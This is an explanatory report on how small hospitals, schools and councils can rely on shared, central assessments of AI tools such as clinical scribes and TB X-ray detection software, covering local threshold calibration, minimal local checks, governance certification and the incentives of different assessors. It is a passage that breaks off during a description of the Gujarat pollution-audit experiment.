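# Pooled assessment of AI tools for institutions that cannot evaluate them

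## What pooled assessment is and why small institutions use it

In pooled assessment, one body examines an AI tool and many institutions use the result, either instead of examining the tool themselves or as a starting point for their own examination. Small hospitals, clinics, schools, colleges and councils use it because they buy much the same tools as large organisations but employ few or no people who could test them.

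Take a medical practice with two doctors that wants an AI scribe, which is software that records a consultation and drafts the medical note from it. Scribes have spread fast: Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 73% of US hospitals used AI for this purpose in 2025. To choose well among the vendors, the practice would have to do roughly the following:

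- Compare drafted notes with recordings of real consultations and count what the software left out, got wrong or made up. The sample needs patients with strong accents, patients who speak through an interpreter, children, and noisy rooms.
- Find out where the recordings go, how long the vendor keeps them, which subcontractors can reach them and whether anyone trains a model on them.
- Check the vendor's security, which means reading an audit report or the results of a staged attack and noticing what they leave out.
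- Work out whether the law treats the tool as a medical device, what patients must consent to, and who pays if a wrong note harms somebody.
- See whether the notes land in the right place in the practice's record system, and whether the doctors still save time once they have corrected them.
- Repeat a good part of this whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

Assessing an AI tool that writes clinical notes takes a clinician, a statistician, a security engineer and a lawyer. A small medical practice has only the clinicians, who are busy seeing patients. It also has too few cases to test the tool well. Suppose that 2 in every 100 notes contain a serious error. A doctor who checks 50 notes has a 36% chance of finding no serious errors (0.98 to the power of 50) and could honestly conclude that the tool is safe. Someone who checks 1,000 notes would expect to find about 20 with serious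 errors.

The *buyer* is the institution that buys and uses the tool, and the *vendor* makes or sells it. An *assessor* examines a tool on behalf of many buyers and gives them a *verdict*, which may be a listing, a score, a certificate, conditional advice or a refusal. *Local diligence* is the checking a buyer does itself, before and during use, on its own data, staff and circumstances. *Local validation* is the part of local diligence that measures the tool's performance on the buyer's own cases. A *pooled assessment* is one examination whose result many buyers use instead of local diligence or as a start for it.

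### The forms it takes

Arrangements that fit this definition differ a great deal in how closely anyone looks at the tool.

| Form | Who does the work | What the buyer receives | What the buyer still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared questionnaire | A group of buyers writes one set of questions, and the vendor answers it once | The vendor's answers | Read them, judge them, ask for proof |
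| Self-certified registry | The vendor declares that it meets set criteria, and the registry's operator publishes the declaration | A name on a public list | Nearly everything, starting with whether the declaration is true |
| Prequalified list | A central purchasing body scores the vendors' bids and sometimes tests the products | Vendors it may buy from without running its own tender, often on ready-made contract terms | Choose among them and test the fit with its own systems and people |
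| Central testing | A laboratory or expert team runs the tool on test cases | Measured performance, sometimes broken down by patient group | Judge whether the test cases resemble its own, then monitor the tool in use |
| Health technology assessment (HTA) | A public body reviews the evidence on clinical benefit and cost | A recommendation, often with conditions, and a list of evidence gaps | Meet the conditions, find the money, decide whether its patients match those in the studies |
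| Central data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | One body analyses a product's privacy risks for everyone | A drafted risk analysis | Compare it with its own use of the data, add local risks, adopt it |

A DPIA is the risk analysis that EU and UK data protection law requires before high-risk use of personal data. The registry in the second row relies on *self-attestation*, a vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement, which the operator accepts without independent proof. A buyer who mistakes such a registry for a prequalified list will wrongly assume that someone has inspected the tools. Real schemes also mix the forms, as Ontario does in its prequalified list for AI scribes, which the province calls a "vendor of record" arrangement.

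Central testing can take several forms. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories (2024)*, an article in the medical journal JAMA, proposed a public-private network of laboratories that would test health AI models and share the reports widely. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, set out to build such a network and suggested that each laboratory could hold data on patients from its own part of the country. A laboratory could measure only a model's accuracy and bias, or it could also report results for subgroups of patients or simulate what happens when a clinic with limited staff acts on the model's output. Buyers would learn much more from the simulation, but it would also cost much more to run.

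### Why one assessment costs less than many

Much of the work on the scribe list gives the same result whoever does it. The vendor's subcontractors and security audit are the same for every practice, so the second practice to investigate them learns what the first already knew. Economists would call the investigation a fixed cost.

In a hypothetical but plausible case, 500 buyers each spend 40 hours evaluating the same tool, for a total of 20,000 hours. If one assessor instead spends 400 hours and each buyer spends 4 hours on the remaining work, the total is 400 + 500 × 4 = 2,400 hours, a saving of 88%. Pooling saves time whenever *F* + *Nr* < *Nc*, or *N* > *F*/(*c* − *r*), where *N* is the number of buyers, *c* is the hours each buyer would spend working alone, *F* is the assessor's hours and *r* is the hours of work left for each buyer. With these figures the threshold is 400/36, so twelve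 buyers are enough.

The buyers still contribute 2,000 of the 2,400 hours. Doubling the assessor's effort to 800 hours raises the total only to 2,800, while asking each buyer for 20 hours instead of 4 raises it to 10,400. With this many buyers, an extra hour of local diligence from each one adds far more to the total than an extra hour of central assessment, which creates a constant temptation to cut the local part.

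The calculation overstates the hours that pooling saves, since few small buyers would really spend 40 hours on an evaluation. If each would otherwise spend one hour reading the vendor's brochure, the total without pooling is 500 hours, and pooling uses nearly five times as many. The extra hours produce an evaluation that none of the 500 would have had. *Fierce Healthcare's CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* quotes a participant at a 2024 CHAI meeting who said that hospitals collectively spend a fortune on the same technology, but since each works alone, "the quality of that evaluation is just what they can afford to do".

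Evaluating AI tools strains large organisations too. Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres and more than 200 clinics in the American Midwest, sends each new AI product to a governance committee and then to its own data analysts for validation. David Newman, its chief medical officer for virtual care, told Axios (*Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*) that this takes a great deal of resources, still relies on outside studies, and is hardly sustainable for smaller systems. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, argues in *State of Digital Local Government* that central assurance of suppliers would save effort for councils, and for vendors, who would otherwise answer the same questions repeatedly.

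### Who can evaluate a tool now

The best figures on this come from the American Hospital Association (AHA), whose annual survey of US hospitals' information technology has asked those with predictive models (software that scores, say, a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission) what share of the models they have evaluated on local data. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in the journal *Health Affairs*. According to a University of Minnesota summary of their study, about 65% of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had checked accuracy and 44% had checked for bias. Healthcare Dive reported from the same study that hospitals were more likely to check if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger system.

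Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, extended the analysis for the US health department. By 2024, 71% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias. The averages hide a wide spread:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Evaluated accuracy of all or most models | Evaluated bias | Monitored after launch |
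| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

A hospital's size matters less than whether it belongs to a hospital system. The largest hospitals lead the smallest by 9 points on accuracy, while system members lead independent hospitals by 35. That second gap was 22 points a year earlier, and it widened because system members improved by 10 points while independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%.

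The wording of the survey question may explain part of the gap between system members and independent hospitals. The question in AHA (2025) covers evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a forty-bed hospital can answer yes because a team at headquarters did the work for all the system's hospitals. If hospitals answer this way, part of the gap reflects a private form of pooled assessment that independent hospitals cannot join.

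Everson, Nong and Richwine's *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) used the same 2024 survey with a slightly larger set of hospitals and found that 32.6% of model users carried out none of the three checks (accuracy, bias, monitoring) for most or all of their models. Weaker evidence suggests that small hospitals also devote a smaller share of their budgets to AI governance. A market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, summarised by Advisory Board (2025), put the median share of IT quality or safety budgets that goes to AI governance at 2.3% in small hospitals and 6.8% in large health systems. According to AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), many rural hospitals lack the patient volume, expertise and resources to adapt and maintain AI models, so they share the two-doctor practice's problem of having too few patients.

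These surveys leave much unanswered. The AHA asks what share of its models a hospital evaluated, but not how it evaluated them or what it found, so a few hours' checking counts the same as a six-month trial. One person answers for each hospital. About half of hospitals replied in 2024, and *From exchange to action*, another analysis of that survey, notes that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to reply. The analysts weight the answers to correct for such differences, but weighting cannot help if the hospitals that reply are also the more careful ones. The survey does not cover two-doctor practices. Its evaluation figures also concern predictive models, whereas the scribe is generative AI. In 2025 the AHA added a question on evaluating generative tools, but Richwine and colleagues report only adoption from that year's answers. Their figures suggest that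 evaluating generative tools is a pressing matter for small hospitals. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjustment for other characteristics, but showed no significant gap for generative AI.

No survey of schools includes the question put to hospitals. The nearest equivalent is *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, with 607 responses from US school districts. Some 56% of districts require vendors to provide information on the safety of their products, and fewer ask for evidence on matters such as design or usability. Requiring information from a vendor is a much weaker check than testing the tool, so the school and hospital percentages are not comparable. In the same survey, 58% of districts said they had too few staff to support the technology used for teaching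 and learning. According to Education Week (2026), vetting usually involves a data processing agreement, a security questionnaire, and legal, privacy and security reviews. An official in Allentown, Pennsylvania, told the paper that the burden of these decisions falls entirely on the individual district.

English councils seem to be in a similar position, though survey response rates are low. About three in ten councils answered the LGA's late 2024 survey, *Local government data capacity and capability*, and 67% of respondents named a shortage of data professionals as a barrier. *AI in local government (2026)* found that specialist AI staff are few and unevenly spread across councils.

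Buyers that lack the capacity to evaluate AI tools do not necessarily want someone else's verdict. When CoSN asked what part state education agencies should play in keeping students safe around AI tools, 24% of respondents wanted a state-approved set of options and 55% preferred non-binding guidance. In Washington, DC, local education agencies (LEAs) ranked procurement recommendations or vetting templates last of seven kinds of support, ahead only of the option that they needed no support, according to *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026), a report from OSSE, the city's education office.

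### Three worries

Pooling may displace local judgement. A practice that finds a scribe on an approved list may buy it without reading the reasons or adding any check of its own, which is called *mechanical reliance*. But a tool's performance can change from place to place. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, argued in 2024 that a hospital has to validate AI in the setting where it uses it, and Axios gave the example of an algorithm that learned from patients in Boston and may fail in Santa Fe. Participants at the CHAI meeting raised the same concern about big health systems testing tools for rural ones, whose patients may be missing from the data. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that only one of 14 studies of predictive AI in rural America had tested its model in a different place.

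A second worry is that one mistake reaches every buyer. If 500 buyers choose separately and each has a 10% chance of picking a bad tool, about 50 of them will go wrong. If all 500 follow an assessor that errs 2% of the time, an average of only 10 buyers per decision end up with a bad tool, but the errors arrive together, with all 500 buyers affected in one decision out of 50. This is *correlated failure*, and schemes outside AI, such as the US federal programme that clears cloud services for government agencies, carry the same risk. The comparison exaggerates how separate buyers are today, since many hospitals already share a supplier and would fail together. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, and Richwine and colleagues found that 53% of all hospitals used a single such company, Epic.

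The third worry is that nobody is clearly responsible. When an approved scribe leaves an allergy out of a note, the practice can point to the list, the assessor can point to what the vendor told it, and the vendor can point to the doctor who signed the note. Responsibility is often divided even before an assessor is involved. In the 2024 hospital survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four.

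How much these worries matter depends on what the buyer would do without a pooled assessment, and small institutions would often do no check at all. EdSurge's *School IT Officials Worried About AI Adoption, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that schools often rely on the vendor's own data and lack the means to review software themselves. Kim Whitman, who campaigns against smartphones in childhood, told EdSurge that nobody was confirming the products' safety and that a district's IT director could not possibly do it. Most hospitals check some of their predictive models, but a buyer needs a check on the particular tool it is about to use. In 2024, 82% of hospitals evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy and another 15% answered "don't know", which would leave about 3% that checked none. However, 59% of independent hospitals could not say that they had evaluated even most of theirs.

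## Deciding which checks to share and which each buyer keeps

Buyers should share a check when its result is the same for all of them and keep it when the result depends on the site. One careful reading of a vendor's security audit will do for everyone, but nobody outside a clinic can work out whether its two nurses have time to follow up thirty alerts a day. When a check seems to fall in between, buyers can ask whether the result would change if it were done for a different buyer.

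| Check | Does the answer change with the buyer? | Work for the assessor | Work left for the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | No | Read the audit report, test the vendor's defences | Manage its own logins and connections |
| Contract terms | Rarely | Negotiate one set of terms | Add what local law or funding rules demand |
| Training data | No | Find out whose data the vendor used | Compare those people with its own patients or pupils |
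| Where data is stored | Only if the vendor sells several versions | Establish the location and how long data stays there | Make sure it is buying the version the assessor examined |
| Accuracy | Yes | Compare products on the same cases, group by group | Run the tool on its own recent cases |
| Alert threshold | Yes | Publish results at several thresholds | Choose one that its staff can cope with |
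| Workflow | Yes | Describe how other buyers fitted the tool in | Try it with its own staff |
| People who act on the output | Yes | Write training material | Name them and train them |

Every row in the table leaves the buyer something to do. For example, an assessor may correctly approve a vendor's security while a school has not closed the accounts of staff who left last year.

Buyers can also share the method for a check when its results differ from buyer to buyer. The World Health Organization's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, gives tuberculosis programmes that use AI to read chest X-rays a ready-made study protocol and an online calculator. A programme uploads its own results, and the calculator works out how many cases the software would catch or miss at each setting and what the follow-up tests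 would cost.

WHO lets one study cover several sites if they serve the same kind of people in the same kind of setting, so ten similar village clinics could share one local check. It advises separate studies where conditions differ a lot, as between a big-city hospital, a health centre that screens miners and a rural community. Thailand also has a check at the national level. RCRT (2026), the country's college of radiologists, tested a Dutch product called CAD4TB on 1,012 images from a Thai dataset.

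### One tool at two sites

Suppose an assessor tests a tool that flags patients who may have some condition. It finds a sensitivity of 90%, meaning the tool flags 90% of people with the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it flags only 10% of people without it. Two hospitals buy the tool, one where 10% of patients have the condition and one where 1% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
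| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the condition | 100 | 10 |
| Flagged and have it | 90 | 9 |
| Flagged and do not have it | 90 | 99 |
| Missed | 10 | 1 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 8% |

If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, the share of flags that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). The assessor's figures are correct at both hospitals, but staff at the second chase eleven false alarms for every real case flagged, because fewer patients there are ill and the 10% error rate among healthy people applies to 990 patients instead of 900. For half its flags to be correct there, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

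Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Eleven wasted tests per case may be acceptable if the test is cheap and harmless, but if each flag calls out an emergency team at night, staff will soon start to ignore it. The same reasoning applies to a school that buys software to predict which pupils will drop out, where a false alarm may mean a worrying call to a parent.

The assessor can do most of this work too. Suppose a buyer wants at least one flag in five to be right. If the tool has 90% sensitivity and specificity, at least 2.7% of people at the buyer's site must have the condition. The assessor could print that minimum next to its verdict. The buyer would then need only the percentage for its own site, which it can usually estimate from last year's records.

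Small differences in how a buyer uses a tool can move it from one column of the table to the other. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, a chapter of its TB guidelines, gives the share of people with TB as under 5% where a programme screens the general public and 10–20% where patients arrive at a clinic needing evaluation for TB. A district that does both with one licence for one product counts as two sites in this sense.

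### Accuracy also changes from place to place

The example flatters the tool, since it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay put. They often move.

The best-known case is a model from Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen well one. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays and still missed two thirds of the patients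 with sepsis.

TB screening provides fuller and more recent evidence, because many countries use the same few products in very different places. The software reads a chest X-ray and returns a score, from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1 depending on the product. The programme picks a threshold and sends everyone who scores above it for a sputum test, which looks for the disease directly.

*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 reports on how TB-detection software performs across groups and settings. One product, qXR, kept a sensitivity of about 91% among hospital inpatients in Lima, but its specificity there was only 32–44%, probably because many of the patients had other lung diseases. In a Zambian study, the software caught 90% of cases among people without HIV and 82% among people with it. Scars from earlier TB reduce the software's accuracy most. In South African data,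 qXR's specificity was 87.3% among people who had never had TB and 37.3% among those who had.

A buyer can make good use of such figures if the assessor reports them for each group. If the two South African figures hold, a programme where 1% of the people screened have had TB before should expect a specificity of about 87%, and one where half have should expect about 62%. Either programme could work this out without a data scientist, but not from a single average. These estimates are only a guide, because the South African study selected its cases and controls separately and counted some people still on treatment as having had TB.

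Chen and colleagues' short narrative review is better evidence of how much performance can vary than of how often it does, because one author chose the studies and nobody formally scored them for bias. The review also reports a success in five countries, where CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity and 70.3% specificity overall among people with symptoms. The researchers had fitted the threshold to those same patients, so the study shows that a product can work across several countries but not whether a threshold from one country would have worked in another.

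### Central evaluation with a local threshold

WHO has divided the work on these products in much the same way. It evaluates the software centrally and tells each programme to set its own threshold.

For the central part of the assessment, WHO required X-rays that the developers had never had when building or testing their software. WHO had evaluators set each of three products to the threshold at which it caught 90% of TB cases. Experts who met in 2020 compared each product's specificity with that of human readers, without knowing which brand was which. They recommended the software for people aged 15 and over. In 2024 WHO invited more manufacturers to submit products, and FIND, a Geneva foundation that works on diagnostic tests, ran them on its validation platform. Six met the standard, according to a June 2025 announcement republished by EATG, a patients' organisation, as *WHO approves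 six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

A central comparison is useful even though accuracy varies by site. Chen and colleagues describe a South African evaluation of 12 commercial TB-screening products. When researchers set each product to catch about 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 32.5% to 67.7%. Among 1,000 people without TB, the worst product would send 675 for a needless sputum test and the best would send 323. A district clinic could not run 12 products side by side to find these differences itself.

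The same evaluation shows why the assessor cannot just recommend a threshold. A threshold score of 0.5 caught 89.1% of cases with one product and fewer than half with another. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, warns that no single threshold gives the same results across products, versions of one product and uses.

Manufacturers recommend thresholds, and two recent field studies tested what would have happened if programmes had accepted them. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda at tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs. For most of the study they asked everyone who scored 0.1 or more on qXR to give sputum. They estimate that the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 would have caught 79.1% of the people with TB, compared with 89.9%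 at 0.1. The lower threshold would also require more tests, for about 164 of every 1,000 people without TB instead of 52.

The team did not test people who scored below 0.1 and assumed that 0.1% of them had TB. If the true figure was 0.3%, the two sensitivities would fall to 65.6% and 74.5%. The gain from the lower threshold is roughly 9 to 11 percentage points either way.

In Manila, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) set its threshold with much less data. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*. MSF already screened people from a truck, where on-site radiologists sent about 35% of them (224 of 641) for a sputum test. Before relying on CAD4TB, the team ran those 641 X-rays through it and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would refer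 as many people as the radiologists had. To be cautious, the team started at 25 and monitored the results.

The laboratory could handle 30 referrals a day and the truck screened up to 87 people, so the programme could refer at most 35%. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. That rate came from 88 people, of whom the software referred 33 when the limit allowed about 31, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the old X-rays had already suggested that a threshold of 25 would fill the laboratory. Eight months later the team found that only 1.5% of tests were positive among people who had scored from 28 to 31, and raised the threshold to 32. On the earlier data this change would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests and missed 88 cases, more than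 a quarter.

Matching the radiologists' referral rate also reproduces any errors they made. People below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a radiologist overrode the software, so the study must have undercounted missed cases at any threshold. WHO's full calibration study avoids this by testing everyone, whatever their score, but it needs about 6,900 participants at 2% prevalence and 90% expected sensitivity. Carnimeo and colleagues call it the most rigorous approach but say that some programmes could not manage it. The Stop TB Partnership lists four strategies, from "set and forget" to the full study, with two kinds of gradual adjustment in between.

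Local tailoring helps less as it gets finer. When Sung and colleagues set separate thresholds for men and women in two age groups, sensitivity rose from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. A small programme gains far more from setting one sensible threshold for everybody than from splitting it into four.

Software updates can invalidate an earlier assessment. Chen and colleagues report that the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 between two versions of a product called Lunit. Programmes that kept the old threshold would have seen specificity fall from 45.8% to 23.1%. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review with a WHO co-author, say that central benchmarking does not replace local verification and that programmes should verify again after any substantial update.

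Other assessors could also copy WHO's practice of varying the standard by setting. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), which sets targets for developers, describes three kinds of test. One needs only moderate sensitivity, because WHO intends it for places that existing screening does not reach. An assessor of school or hospital software could likewise issue separate verdicts for separate uses, which would leave each buyer less to work out.

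### A minimum local check

Small buyers may accept the need for local checks and still have nobody to run them. Interviewees in Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation*, a 2023 web page for the English health service, doubted that every health setting could find the resources for local validation, and they thought clinicians might not welcome the job of gatekeeper. They also warned against "blind" acceptance of tests that others had run on different patients. Their suggestions included having local specialists or a central body do the validation.

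A clinic, school or council without data scientists can still do something useful in five steps. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. Confirm the intended use. Write down whose cases the tool will handle, what goes into it, and what staff will do after a flag and after no flag. Compare this with what the assessor tested. WHO's TB recommendation, for example, does not cover children under 15 or X-rays from the side. Check also what the assessor counted as a right answer. Chen and colleagues cite a study of migrants in which Lunit came first at finding TB that a laboratory could confirm, while CAD4TB came first at finding anything an expert reader would call abnormal. If the uses do not match, the verdict does not apply.

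2. Run recent cases silently. Take the last 200 cases in order, without picking them, and put them through the exact version on offer. The results must not reach anyone who is making decisions about those people. Settle the data protection terms first, since sending old records to a vendor is already a use of personal data. Then count the flags. A tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity, at a site where 10% have the condition, should flag about 36 of the 200, and chance will usually keep the count between 25 and 47. If it flags 70, the patients, the equipment, the version or the threshold differs from what the assessor tested, and the buyer should find out which before going further. Nobody has to know who was really ill to do this.

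3. Review the disagreements. An experienced member of staff looks at every case that the tool flagged and staff had not, and every case that staff had flagged and the tool did not. Add 20 random cases that neither flagged, because people and software can miss the same thing. Look for patterns, such as one X-ray machine, one first language or one age group that accounts for most of the trouble.

4. Name an owner. This person can switch the tool off without waiting for a committee, receives the vendor's notices of changes, records the version and threshold in use and reports problems to the assessor. The owner does not have to be technical but does need a deputy.

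5. Set a stop rule in writing before the tool goes live. It might require staff to return to the old way of working if the number of flags leaves the expected range two weeks running, if flags pile up faster than anyone can follow them up, or if the vendor changes the model and nobody has repeated the silent run. MSF's ceiling of 35% worked in a similar way, though the team adjusted the threshold when it passed the ceiling and did not have to stop.

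The steps need some adapting for tools that write text. In a silent test of an AI scribe, doctors write their notes as usual, the scribe drafts a second set from the same consultations, and someone compares the two. A school could give a marking tool last term's essays, with names removed, and review those where the tool's grade differs most from the teacher's.

If staff had flagged 30 of the 200 cases and the tool 36, with 22 in common, the reviewer would have 22 disagreements and 20 agreed cases to read. At ten minutes each, that takes seven hours. The remaining steps take another seven, bringing the check to 14 hours, well above the four hours allowed for local work in the earlier estimate for 500 buyers. Pooling would still save 63% of the 20,000 hours that separate evaluations would take. But a buyer with 20 AI tools would need 280 hours, or seven working weeks. It would do better to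 keep the full check for tools that influence someone's care, grades or benefits, and to do only steps 1 and 4 for the rest.

This check catches little besides gross misfits. Among 200 cases at 10% prevalence, only about 20 people have the condition, so a buyer could not reliably tell a tool that misses 10% of them from one that misses 20%. Measuring accuracy takes far more cases, which is a reason to leave it to the assessor. Chen and colleagues propose a longer cycle for TB software, with a fixed version, a representative local validation, subgroup audits and continued monitoring, but note that nobody has yet validated it as a protocol. The shorter check has not been tested in a trial either, and a buyer who already has a favourable verdict may be tempted to skip it.

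### Certifying the buyer's governance

Another approach is to examine the buyer and leave the tools alone. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, a non-profit body that accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas:

- governance
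- data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluation and validation of safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

The certification does not validate or certify any product. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), it also does not evaluate whether a particular use of AI is appropriate.

Ken Grubbs, who runs accreditation and certification at the Joint Commission, told Healthcare Dive that organisations should keep a registry of the AI products they use, track changes to them and monitor them as they would any other quality programme. CHAI, the health AI coalition that proposed a network of testing laboratories, published playbooks on the same subjects just before the launch. The playbooks also cover third-party suppliers, and more than 100 healthcare organisations helped write them.

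Pooled assessment saves work by examining each tool once, and governance certification does so by examining each hospital once. If 500 hospitals each use the same 20 tools, checking every tool at every hospital takes 10,000 checks. Pooled assessment replaces the part of these checks that is the same everywhere with 20 examinations, while certification takes 500, whatever tools the hospitals use. Neither examines a particular tool at a particular hospital, which is where a threshold or an unusual group of patients causes trouble. Certification can at most establish that the hospital has a way to do that check itself.

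The Joint Commission initially took a stricter view of what that should involve. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* reports that the commission's September 2025 guidance with CHAI, which the two bodies described as an "initial, high-level document", recommended local validation and monitoring. The law firm Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) highlights another point, that people with technical experience should fill the key roles.

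For the certification, the Joint Commission considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body, but dropped the idea. William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, explained to Healthcare Dive that in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. He questioned whether a clinic in Oklahoma that needs an ultrasound machine, and is buying one with AI in it, should need seven job titles with different expertise to vet it. Organisations that reviewed the draft also commented on how much work the certification would take, and the Joint Commission made changes.

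The change makes some sense, because a rule that required a data scientist would shut out most of the hospitals that need help, and they would go on using AI without any certificate. But two hospitals can now hold the same certificate when one has a team that reruns its models every month and the other has a manager with a spreadsheet, and a patient or an insurer cannot tell them apart. A certified hospital may also have nobody who would notice that a tool's specificity had halved after an update, even if its policy requires someone to.

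Hospitals also decide for themselves which tools their governance covers. Walders told Healthcare Dive that people had asked him whether AI in the laundry's washing machines needs review. His answer was "It's up to you", though he would leave the washing machines out and probably include a CT scanner. An AI scribe is harder to classify, since a hospital could treat it as office software and leave it out, even though its mistakes end up in patients' records.

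It is too early to say whether certified hospitals use AI more safely than others. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, earned the first certificate in July 2026, but it already had a formal governance structure and did its own evaluation and monitoring of AI tools. It is still unclear how well the scheme suits the clinic in Oklahoma, or whether that clinic can apply. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation may apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation, whereas Healthcare Innovation mentions only hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems.

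The Joint Commission could recover some of what it gave up by having its reviewers pick one clinical tool from the hospital's registry and ask to see the silent run, the list of disagreements, the owner's name and the stop rule. They would not need to ask for job titles. A clinic with no technical staff could produce all four items, while a large network with an impressive committee might not be able to.

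## Choosing the assessor and who pays it

Once buyers have decided which checks to share, they need an assessor to do them. The assessor needs money and access to vendors' tools, and either need can bias its verdicts in the vendors' favour. Buyers can choose among four kinds of assessor.

| Assessor | Incentive to approve | Access to the tool | When funding falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agency | Weak, unless ministers want fast adoption | Strong where law or purchasing rules compel vendors | Queues grow, or a new government ends the work |
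| Cooperative owned by buyers | Moderate, since some members already own the tool | As strong as the members' combined purchasing | Members leave, dues rise, repeat checks lapse |
| Industry coalition with vendor members | Considerable, since vendors pay dues and help write the tests | Easy with members, harder with outsiders | It turns to whoever still pays, or changes its purpose |
| Commercial assessor hired by the vendor | Strong, since approval brings the next contract | Good, but on the vendor's terms | It cuts its prices and then its testing |

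A government agency earns nothing by approving a tool, but its work depends on who is in power. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the Biden administration backed private testing laboratories for health AI, citing the Food and Drug Administration's lack of staff. In October 2025 Trump administration officials wrote that they would not force taxpayers to fund the laboratories. The National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, has piloted its own laboratory but describes it as a resource for researchers, so it would not help a clinic choose an AI scribe.

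A cooperative's members have to live with a bad tool, so they have good reason to want an honest assessment, but paying for it is difficult. If an assessor's hour costs $150 (an assumed figure), the 400-hour examination in the earlier example costs $60,000, which is $120 each for 500 buyers but $5,000 each for 12. Buyers who don't pay can also learn the verdict, so every buyer has a reason to let the others pay. Large hospitals that join may be the vendor's competitors as well as its customers. Fierce Healthcare reported that hospitals and companies at the 2024 CHAI meeting worried about exposing their intellectual property to a laboratory inside a rival institution.

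The commercial assessor has the clearest conflict of interest, because the vendor chooses it, pays it and can choose another next year. For example, vendors hire their own assessors in the US federal programme that clears cloud services. People at the CHAI meeting pointed out that a vendor who pays may expect approval, and would add the cost to its prices. Buyers therefore pay whether or not the vendor is billed, so who picks the assessor and whether the fee depends on the result matter more than who pays the fee.

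### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on that point comes from outside AI. Since 1996 Gujarat, a state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

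Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. For two years these plants had audits on new terms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
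- Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

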